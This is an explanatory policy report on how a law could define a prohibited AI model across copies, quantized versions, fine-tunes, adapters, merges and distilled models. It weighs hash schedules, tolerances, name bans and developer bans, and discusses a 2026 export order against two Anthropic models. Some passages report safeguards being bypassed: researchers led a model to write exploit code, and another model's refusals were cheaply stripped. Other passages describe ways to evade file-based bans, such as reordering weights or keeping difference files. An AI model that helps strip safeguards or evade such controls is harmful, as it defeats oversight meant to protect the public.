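# How the law could define a prohibited AI model when it can be modified, distilled or retrained

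## How an AI model is copied, altered and rebuilt

A law that prohibits an AI model has to define what counts as that model before a court can decide whether a defendant possessed it. Physically, an AI model is a set of numbers in one or more files. People routinely copy these files, compress them, train them further, blend them with other files and use them to generate training material for new models. Any of these steps can result in a model that does much the same work as the banned one but has a different name, a different size or almost none of the same numbers. The law could cover one particular file, everything made from that file, every model trained on its answers, or every model that can do what it does.

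Developers routinely alter models in these ways. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models using records from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations, many made by outside developers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found that a layer of intermediary organisations between original developers and users now compresses, adapts and repackages models. A legislator who banned a model like IBM's would have to decide how to treat its descendants.

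### Weights, training and cost

The numbers in the files are the model's weights. To produce an answer, a program converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights. Legal texts are often vague about where the model ends and the product around it begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the weights fit together. A system is the model plus other components, such as an interface. The distinction matters because a setting outside the weights can change how well the model performs. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, describes a "thinking" mode that users switch on with a flag in the request. This mode raises the smaller model's scores in mathematical reasoning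 by up to 20 points without changing any weights.

Training gives the weights their values. The developer usually starts from random numbers, has the model predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and adjusts the weights so that the predictions improve. The standard estimate of the work involved, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a series of open models, is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

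Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For ordinary training, the cost calculation assumes 15% to 35% utilisation, which is the share of the chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. The chip is a GPU that can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On these assumptions, 10^24 operations cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The rental range is reasonable for 2026, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year rental of a comparable chip at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Training costs more on older hardware. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about €500,000 for a complete run of 5.7 × 10^22 operations, most of it on chips of an earlier generation,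 while the same calculation gives at most $320,000.

### Ways of reusing the weights

A copy of an AI model has exactly the same weights as the original. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and whoever copies it pays only for storage and transfer.

Quantization copies a model with its weights rounded. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a common 4-bit format that divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale *s* for each block. It replaces each weight with a whole number *q* from −8 to 7, and the running program uses *s* × *q* in place of the original weight. Each block allows only sixteen values, so almost every weight changes slightly. With a more elaborate 4-bit format, Kurt cut the file size of an 8-billion-weight model by 69% in 42 seconds on a server without GPUs. The model's average score on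 five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15.

Those benchmarks consist of short questions. The evidence is more mixed for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in four coding agents at 4 bits. One of them did work differently, as the solutions it wrote without a test run fell from 17 to none, while those it reached by running and revising its code rose from 10 to 25. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) also found no detectable change in task success across ten comparisons, but argues that the unchanged score hides real damage. Dong and colleagues, however, found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use and 10% to 15% on real-world applications, according to the summary in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction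 Tasks* (2026). A model just above a legal limit for long tasks might therefore drop below it through compression alone.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, starting from its current weights. Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that it is technically the same process as the original training, with less computing and more selective data. In the three model families they plot, it took less than 10% of the original training compute. For EngGPT2, the final stages, including fine-tuning, took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 ways of adapting a trained model and note that writers use "fine-tuning" for changes to all the weights, to some of them, or to an added module.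 They also point to editing methods that alter behaviour substantially with negligible computing, so the amount of computing a change takes is a poor guide to its effect.

An adapter holds the results of fine-tuning in a separate file. The leading method, LoRA, leaves each table of weights *W* as it is and trains two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*. The running program then uses

*W′* = *W* + *γBA*,

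where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter file contains *A* and *B* and none of the base model's numbers. One adapter that *MinT* (2026) measured took up 252 mebibytes, about 3.3% of the size of its base model. Experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* show that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning (training by reward), and fall behind when the dataset outgrows the adapter's capacity. A guide to reproducing those results, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, puts the computing needed at about 67% of full fine-tuning. The adapter does nothing alone. Unless its maker folds it into the base model, a user has to load both, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells its customers.

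Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, most simply by averaging each pair or set of corresponding numbers. It requires only arithmetic on the files, with no training. The merged model contains each parent's weights in diluted form. Because it has more than one parent, a record of model ancestry that includes merges is a network rather than a family tree.

### Ways of rebuilding without the weights

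Distillation transfers behaviour from one model to another. The developer collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model to produce similar ones. If the teacher is available only as an online service, the student usually learns from its text alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this method works on any such service. Distilling a narrow skill can be very cheap. For *StepGap* (2026), a tool that looks for missing evidence in chains of reasoning, developers trained a 7-billion-weight student on 1,000 examples labelled by a larger system. This took two hours on one GPU and $8 in fees, and the student kept 87% of the teacher's score.

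Distillation transfers broader abilities less evenly. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student model with 3 billion weights solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems before training and 52% to 55% after training on the worked answers of commercial models. On a harder set it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on plain questions and answers. Distilling at a larger scale helps, and some developers have done so. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume that model reuse in general, including distillation, could reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

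In independent retraining, another team trains a model without using the banned model's weights or answers, so at most the method carries over. The team uses the published data, code and settings, or works out its own. Some developers publish everything this requires. Xu and colleagues released the weights, data, code and recipes for Apertus 1.5 so that outsiders can retrace each stage. A recipe also saves its user the work of finding it. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. Most of the remainder went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. It is uncertain how much of this spending a follower avoids. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers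 need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share does not.

### Model M and nine objects related to it

This report uses an invented example to compare definitions on equal terms. Model L is lawful, and anyone can download it. It has 70 billion weights, and its developer used 10^25 operations to train it, which corresponds to about 24 trillion tokens and, at Denain and Wu's rates, a cost of between $12 million and $56 million. A second developer trained L further with 2 × 10^24 operations, for another $2.4 million to $11 million, and released the result as Model M. The further training adjusted L's weights but left its architecture unchanged. The law bans M because its ability to complete long tasks without human help exceeds a legal limit.

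These proportions are close to those of real projects. The 70-billion-weight model in *Apertus* (2025) took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and around six million GPU-hours to train. Xu and colleagues then trained it on two trillion more tokens, using roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, and left its architecture unchanged. M's extra training is somewhat larger in proportion, at a fifth of L's.

The table sets out nine objects that an enforcer might find after the ban. The costs cover computing only, at the same rates.

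| Case | Object | What it takes from M | Rough cost of making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An exact copy of M | Every weight, unchanged | Storage and transfer |
| 2 | M at 4-bit precision, in another file format | Every weight, rounded | Minutes on a server |
| 3 | M fine-tuned for medical coding with 10^23 operations, after which it falls below the limit | The weights, altered | $120,000 to $560,000 |
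| 4 | An average of 30% M and 70% of a lawful fine-tune of L | The weights, diluted | Arithmetic on two files |
| 5 | An adapter made for M, held without M | No weights, only changes that fit M | Less than a full fine-tune |
| 6 | A smaller model trained on a million of M's answers | Behaviour | Under $300, plus the answers |
| 7 | A model trained on a web crawl in which some pages were written by M | Traces of behaviour, unsought | That of any new model |
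| 8 | M's published recipe, applied to L by another team | The method | $2.4 million to $11 million |
| 9 | A model of different design, with M's score, from a team that never heard of M | Nothing | That of any new model |

The figure for case 6 assumes answers of 1,000 tokens each and an existing student model with 8 billion weights, trained on them once. Records of long tasks would be many times longer and take proportionally more compute, though still very little compared with training M.

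Case 4 looks like a simple matter of percentages until one writes it out. Let *m* be the changes that M's developer made to L, and *f* the changes in the lawful fine-tune. The merged model is then

0.3(*L* + *m*) + 0.7(*L* + *f*) = *L* + 0.3*m* + 0.7*f*.

M supplied 30% of the mixture, but everything M shares with L is lawful anyway. M's distinct contribution to the merged model is three tenths of *m*. The formula does not show whether that is enough to preserve M's ability at long tasks, so someone would have to test the merged model.

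Cases 6 and 7 differ in what the developer did, but the finished models may look alike. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, because a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

The model in case 8 shares an ancestor, L, with M but does not descend from M. Both teams started from L and followed the same steps, so the two models' weights may be very similar even though neither team used the other's files. The model in case 8 will probably score close to M.

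The example sets the scores of cases 3 and 9. Case 3 descends directly from M but no longer has the ability the legislator feared, while case 9 has that ability but no connection to M. A definition based on descent will tend to cover case 3 and miss case 9, and one based on ability will tend to do the reverse.

### What each definition has to answer

Three questions apply to every definition. One is which of the nine cases it covers, and whether those are the cases the ban is meant to cover. A definition can fail by missing an equivalent of M or by covering a harmless medical tool.

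The definition also determines what an enforcer must prove, and some facts are much harder to establish than others. Anyone with both model files can show that they are identical. Proving that one model's weights descend from another's requires access to both sets of weights or to the developer's records. Proving that a student model learned from another model's answers may depend on logs held by a company abroad. If the definition relies on a score, the model must be tested, and the parties can dispute the test.

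Someone who downloads a model sees a name, a file size, a format and perhaps a model card, the page on which the uploader describes it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of the models on Hugging Face, and a derived model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's. The person downloading a file may therefore have no way to find out that it contains 30% of M. How much that matters depends on whether the offence requires the person to have known certain facts or imposes strict liability, under which possession is enough.

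## Defining a banned model by its file

The narrowest definition of Model M is a list of its files. The legislator attaches a schedule to the ban that lists each file's cryptographic hash, a number anyone can compute from the file's contents with a free program. A person possesses M if the hash of any file on their disk matches one on the schedule.

### How a hash identifies a file

The US standards agency NIST specifies widely used hash functions in its *Secure Hash Standard* (2015). One of them, SHA-256, divides a file into blocks of 512 bits (ones and zeros). It mixes the first block into a fixed starting number through a set series of operations, mixes the next block into the result, and continues to the end of the file. The final result is the hash, which is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file held one word or 140 gigabytes.

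Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in standard text encoding, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, respectively. NIST considers it computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, or to construct an input that produces a chosen hash.

The chance that two different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident is negligible, because there are about 1.2 × 10^77 possible hashes. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face. Even if all of these were different, the chance that any two shared a hash would be about 1 in 10^64.

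American courts already accept hash matches as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that two hashes match, usually without testifying. According to the committee note in the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, identical hashes reliably show that two files are exact duplicates. A defendant can still argue that somebody else put the file on the drive.

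In *United States v. Brillhart*, a case about images of child abuse, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) called hash matching "practically fool-proof". The error estimates it cited from other courts ranged from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9 quintillion, so judges agree more on whether the method is reliable than on how often it fails. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a matched file, but several that require one have still accepted the match as reliable. A statute should still name the hash function. The file in *Brillhart* apparently had an MD5 hash, and researchers have known since 2004 how to build two different files with the same MD5 hash.

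This definition also burdens innocent holders the least, because they can hash their own files and compare the results with the schedule without having a copy of M or understanding how it works. The 48-core server that Wang and colleagues used hashed whole files at 6.5 gigabytes a second, so it would hash M in about 22 seconds. A home computer might need several minutes. Hugging Face already compares file hashes to avoid storing duplicates, and could also compare them with the schedule. It would probably find some matches, since 1.18 million of the files that Wang and colleagues counted were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded someone else's model unchanged.

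### How little the hash covers

The sensitivity that makes a hash certain also makes it easy to avoid. As Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, point out, one changed byte hides everything that a file still shares with its earlier version. Any of the following gives M new hashes:

- converting it from safetensors, a common format for training, to GGUF, a common format for compressed models
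- editing a word in the description at the start of each file
- dividing the weights among files differently
- storing the weights at another precision
- running one step of further training that adjusts every matrix.

People do these things for ordinary reasons, so a holder's model could fall outside the definition without the holder intending it. The definition covers only case 1 of the nine, and only while the files are unchanged. It doesn't cover case 2, the 4-bit copy, which takes a few minutes to make and keeps nearly all of M's ability.

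An authority could extend the schedule by making the popular compressed versions itself and listing their hashes too. The same program with the same settings usually produces the same bytes, so this would cover many of the ready-made copies people download, but not copies made with different settings.

Someone who wants to evade the ban can even change the files without changing what the model computes. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, three hidden units (the intermediate steps of the calculation) and one output.

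| Hidden unit | Weights on the two inputs | Weight on the way to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, −1 | 1 |
| C | −2, 1 | 4 |

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For the inputs 2 and 1:

A = (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4

B = (3 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 5

C = (−2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = −3, which becomes 0

output = (2 × 4) + (1 × 5) + (4 × 0) = 13.

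If the developer saves the units in the order A, B, C, the input weights on disk are 1, 2, 3, −1, −2, 1 and the output weights are 2, 1, 4. In the order C, A, B, they are −2, 1, 1, 2, 3, −1 and 4, 2, 1. The output is now (4 × 0) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 5), which is still 13. Both versions give the same output for every input, because the order in which numbers are added does not affect their total. But both lists of weights have changed, so every file's hash changes, whether the developer saves the lists in one file or two.

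A layer with *n* hidden units has *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). With 58 units, there are already more orders than possible SHA-256 hashes, and layers in large language models have thousands of units, so no schedule could list every order. Adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits through rounding, but this should make little difference to a real model's abilities.

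### Looser ways of matching

One fix is to hash each table of weights, or matrix, separately. The hashes then don't depend on file names, descriptions or how the weights are divided among files, and they still match for any matrices that fine-tuning did not change. In a sample of 1,742 models, Wang and colleagues found that hashing whole files identified 3.8% of the data as duplicate, while hashing matrices separately identified 11.1%. But the match still has to be exact, so adding a few words to a model's vocabulary stops the affected matrix from matching, and quantization or full fine-tuning can change nearly all the matrices.

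The law would also have to state how many matrices must match. If one is enough, the ban could cover lawful models, because the developer of the banned model M may have left unchanged some matrices from L, the lawful model it was built from. If all must match, a holder can avoid the ban by altering one. The sensible course is to remove from the schedule every matrix that M shares with L and require a stated share of the rest to match.

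Putting the weights in a standard order before hashing prevents reordering from changing the hash. Suppose the rule is to sort hidden units by their first input weight, smallest first. Both versions of the tiny network then become C, A, B and have the same hash. This adds almost no risk for innocent holders, since the match must still be exact.

But other changes to the weights also leave the output the same. Doubling A's input weights to 2 and 4 makes it produce 8 instead of 4, and halving its output weight to 1 cancels this out. The network still gives 13, but the sorted file contains different numbers. A longer rule could standardise the scale as well, but it would still fail on the 4-bit copy, whose weights are only approximately M's.

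Covering approximate copies requires a tolerance. Enforcers would find one useful because uploaders' own labels are a poor guide to what a model is. Lan and colleagues found that only 25.8% of 2.75 million model repositories recorded a model family in March 2026, and users often copy or edit these records incorrectly. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the weights directly by their bit distance:

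*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ *H*(*wᵢ*, *w′ᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of weights and *H* counts the bits that differ between two weights in the same position. An exact copy has a distance of 0. They classed two models as belonging to the same family if the distance was below 4, and were right 93.5% of the time. That means 65 errors in every 1,000 comparisons.

A tolerance this wide would be unsuitable for defining M because it could also cover L and its lawful fine-tunes, which belong to the same family. For example, Meta's separate releases Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were only about 4 bits apart. The measure also compares weights position by position, so a copy of M with reordered weights would look unrelated unless someone realigned it first.

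A drafter could instead base the tolerance on the rounding error of the file's storage format. In Kurt's 4-bit format, rounding changes a weight by at most half of its block's scale *s*, apart from a few values at the edge of the range. The law could treat a file as M if nearly all its weights, converted back to ordinary numbers, differ from M's by no more than its format's rounding error. This would bring case 2 back into the definition.

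Even this limit would cover some models that are more than compressed copies, because a fine-tuned model can be closer to M than M's own 4-bit copy is. Wang and colleagues found that the weights of typical base models have a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest weight in a block of 32 is usually around 0.05. This makes *s* about 0.006, so rounding can move a weight by about 0.003. If light fine-tuning changed M's weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, about 99.7% of them would stay within that limit.

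A definition with a tolerance still defines a file if the limit is based on how computers store numbers. If the drafter instead bases the limit on the distances usually observed between related models, a match is evidence that one model descends from another. Wang and colleagues set their threshold of 4 this way. A court applying such a limit would need statistical proof of descent, which belongs to a definition based on inherited weights.

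Tolerances also make it harder for holders to check their own files. To measure the distance from M, they would need M's weights, which the ban forbids them to have. The authority could instead publish a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for similar models. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes such methods for image-recognition networks, which give similar codes to copies but not to separately trained networks. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) proposes a version that needs no additional neural network and amplifies small changes to show where someone has tampered with the weights. Lan and colleagues use fingerprints to estimate the bit distance between two matrices without reading either in full.

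Prosecutors would have to show how often such fingerprints match the wrong model. In *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) noted that the record contained no evidence of how often a Google system that matched "exact or very similar" images matched files that were not identical. The trial court had called the system "exceedingly reliable", and the Eleventh Circuit later distinguished *Brillhart* partly because its record did contain evidence of accuracy.

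### Defining the model as a set of parameters

A legislator could avoid lists and fingerprints by defining the model in words, as a set of parameters (also called weights). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights, produced by machine learning, that define "a particular mathematical function" from inputs to predictions.

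This wording works for the reordered network, which computes the same function as the original, but less well for case 2. Rounding changes the values and, slightly, the function, so a defendant could argue that the 4-bit copy is a different model. The draft also defines "substantial modification", but the term covers a change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It does not settle when altered weights become a new model. That question matters less for the draft than it would for a ban on possession, because the draft mainly regulates developers, who remain responsible for what they release.

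In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined a model by its role, as the core component that a system uses to make inferences, without specifying its contents. Sun and colleagues' definition includes the architecture, so if a ban used it, someone with only M's weights might claim not to have the whole model. That claim would be weak, because M has the same architecture as L, which anyone can download.

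Encrypted copies are harder to identify. Encrypting M with different keys produces different files, so a list of hashes cannot identify them all. Without the key, neither the police nor a company storing a customer's backup can tell that the file contains M. The definitions in the House draft do not mention encryption. A ban could count the encrypted file as M for anyone who has the key or can obtain it, and the storage company could rely on the law's defences for holders.

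M is also too large to store as a single file on many hosting sites. Split into files of about 5 gigabytes, the largest size in Wang and colleagues' sample, it would consist of 28 files. A law that prohibits every listed file is simple to apply, but it makes even one useless fragment illegal. If the law applies only to the complete set, a holder can avoid the ban by deleting one file. The holder could then fill the gap with the corresponding weights from L and might still have a model that performs much like M.

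Two research teams have built storage systems that keep no complete copy of many models, only their differences from a similar model. Someone could likewise save only the bits in which a banned model, M, differs from a similar model, L, then combine that file with a lawful copy of L to restore M exactly. The saved file matches none of M's hashes, but it is as useful as a copy of M to anyone who can download L.

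A better definition would cover any file or set of files that lets the holder recover M's weights, alone or with lawful material. This includes the difference file and an encrypted copy with its key, but excludes a lone fragment. It also excludes the adapter in case 5, which contains changes to M but can't be used to rebuild it. Sun and colleagues would count an adapter as part of the model because nobody uses it alone. A ban that adopted their view and also applied to parts of a model would cover case 5. Adapters are common, making up 388 of the 1,742 repositories in Wang and colleagues' sample.

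The recovery test has an unexpected effect on case 4, the merged model. Its weights are 0.3*M* + 0.7*F*, where *F* is the lawful fine-tune of L. If *F* is public and the holder knows the proportions, then

*M* = (merged model − 0.7*F*) ÷ 0.3.

The division magnifies any rounding error by a factor of about three, so the result is only a close approximation of M. As before, whether it counts as M depends on the tolerance. Whether the merged file counts also depends on what its holder knows, because the person who made it could recover M from it, while someone who downloaded it without a description could not.

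## Defining a banned model by its name or its developer

A legislator can ban a model by name, or ban whatever a named company develops, without describing the model's contents. The United States has done both. Its defence act for 2026 bans the use of AI developed by named Chinese companies in military systems, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two American models by name.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

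On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes more specific wording from the same letter: "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The requirement applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

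The letter was an "is informed" notice, which export officials use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows officials to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers a worldwide rule on these grounds unprecedented (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). If the models themselves were the controlled items, this was also the first time the department had controlled an AI model rather than its weights or source code.

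A ban that names a model should state whether it covers the weights, the online service or both. The distinction matters because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt and get text back. Harvard Law Review argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch. Commerce could reply that customers can use the answers to train a copy. But the regulations already exclude compiled software from the relevant rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it.

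Anthropic had launched the models only three days earlier. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it had about 90 minutes to comply. That was too little time to block only foreign users, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

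On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

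### Two names for one model

In its launch post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic found that this never happened in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. Semafor calls Fable "a weaker version", which is accurate only for the service, since the underlying model is the same.

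Even Anthropic did not use the names consistently. It planned to offer biologists a third configuration, with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards left in place. Anthropic called this configuration Fable 5 in one passage of the launch post and Mythos 5 in another. If Lutnick had restricted only Mythos 5, Anthropic and the government could have disagreed about whether the biologists needed a licence.

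Lutnick avoided that problem by naming both versions, but his partial release treated them differently. From 26 to 30 June, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the more heavily guarded version stayed restricted. This makes little sense as a rule about which model is dangerous, though it does make sense as a rule about which users to trust.

The letter's two wordings also differ in which versions they cover. "Claude Mythos 5 Model" refers to one release, whereas "the Mythos or Fable models" could include later releases as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected users in April. None of the published quotations from the letter mentions modified versions or successors. On 1 September Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again two configurations of one model, and described that model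 as its most capable yet. If the order had still been in force, Anthropic could have argued from the narrower wording that its stronger model needed no licence. The broader wording would have made that argument harder, but the company could have given the next model a different name.

These gaps caused little trouble because the order had only one recipient. Anthropic controlled the models, knew what the names meant and had good reason not to test the order's limits. Lutnick could also write again if the company released something new. A public ban on Model M would have to work for thousands of people who have never dealt with its developer.

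### Similar models under other names

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the capability that worried him was unique to one developer or model. They also asked whether other public models had it, including open-weight models (those anyone can download), and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

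Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, quotes more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives as saying that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". According to keepingpacenews, in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, the signatories pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Both descriptions can be true, since the best model may be only slightly better than the next. But a ban by name doesn't show how large a lead would justify restricting one model but not the others.

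The members of Congress also asked whether the department followed the interagency process for controlling emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The question about other models remains unanswered.

Any lead Anthropic's models had was short-lived. Two House committees reported in November that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They attributed this finding to an American AI developer, which had made it in September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. A lasting ban on Anthropic's two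 models would therefore have left people free to download a fairly close substitute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also said that the substitute's safeguards could be removed for only $4,400, which cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

### What a name adds to the definition

If a statute bans "Model M" without defining it, a court would probably take the name to mean the model that M's developer released, whatever a holder calls the file. Otherwise anyone could escape the ban by renaming the file, and a harmless model that someone uploaded as "Model M" would become illegal.

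This reading is sensible, but it requires the prosecutor to prove that a renamed file is M, using a hash, a comparison of weights or some other evidence of identity. Asking the model its name is not enough, because models such as GLM-5 can get their own names wrong. The name covers the exact copy in case 1 and probably the 4-bit copy in case 2, but a court cannot use it to decide whether the medical fine-tune in case 3 or the merged model in case 4 is still M.

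Adding "or any successor" to the definition would be of limited help, because in ordinary use a successor is the next release in a product line. The word would cover a "Model M 2" from the same developer, even if it had a new design and shared none of M's weights. But it would not naturally describe a copy of M that a hospital altered for its own use.

Banning a model by name gives some innocent holders fair warning, because anyone who sees "Model M" on a download page knows to avoid it. That warning disappears if an uploader changes the label, and people who want to evade the ban are the most likely to change it.

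### Banning everything a company develops

Section 1532 of the defence act defines banned AI by its developer rather than listing individual models. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Defense Department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices, and bars contractors from using it on the department's contracts. The term means any artificial intelligence, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or entities that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of.

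Congress treated other companies less strictly. The Secretary of Defense is required only to consider issuing guidance to remove AI that comes from a "covered artificial intelligence company" and that the secretary finds to be a national security risk. A company is covered if it appears on certain government lists, is domiciled in China or another covered nation, or is under foreign control that it has not adequately mitigated. If the secretary issues the guidance, contractors must follow it too. The secretary can waive either prohibition for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

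Congress did not define "developed by", so it is unclear whether the section allows an American contractor to fine-tune a DeepSeek model and use the result on a defence contract.

The contractor would argue that it developed the model it uses, and that Congress could have written "derived from" if it had wanted to ban altered versions. The word "successor" does not clearly help the government, because "developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" appears to apply to the successor too. The government could object that this reading makes "successor" redundant, since any new DeepSeek model is already AI that DeepSeek developed, and courts prefer to give every word some effect. The grammar still favours the contractor.

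The government has a better argument based on the word "use". Someone who runs a lightly fine-tuned DeepSeek model is still using the product of DeepSeek's training, whoever made the final adjustments. This is clear with an adapter, because the contractor is still running DeepSeek's original weights. Congress also wanted DeepSeek's AI out of military systems, and allowing a model because of a little fine-tuning would defeat that aim. Section 1532 therefore clearly covers the original model running with an adapter and probably covers a light fine-tune. Coverage becomes less certain as the contractor does more of the training, and Congress set no threshold at which the result becomes a new model. A cautious contractor would avoid all of these modified versions or seek a waiver.

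A ban by developer can cover both model M and the medical fine-tune in case 3 only if "developed by" includes everyone who trained a model's weights. The company that released M did only a sixth of the total computing, and L's developer did the rest. If the law assigned each model to whoever did most of the training, M would count as L's developer's model, and a ban on the releasing company's models would miss it. If the law assigned each model to whoever trained it last, the medical fine-tune would escape because of a final step that took less than 1% of the computing.

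The table compares a ban on the name with two readings of a ban on M's developer.

| Case | The name "Model M" | Only the last trainer counts | Every trainer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Medical fine-tune | Unclear | No | Yes |
| 4. Merged model | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| 5. Adapter alone, made by someone else | No | No | No |
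| 6–9. Models without M's weights | No | No | No |

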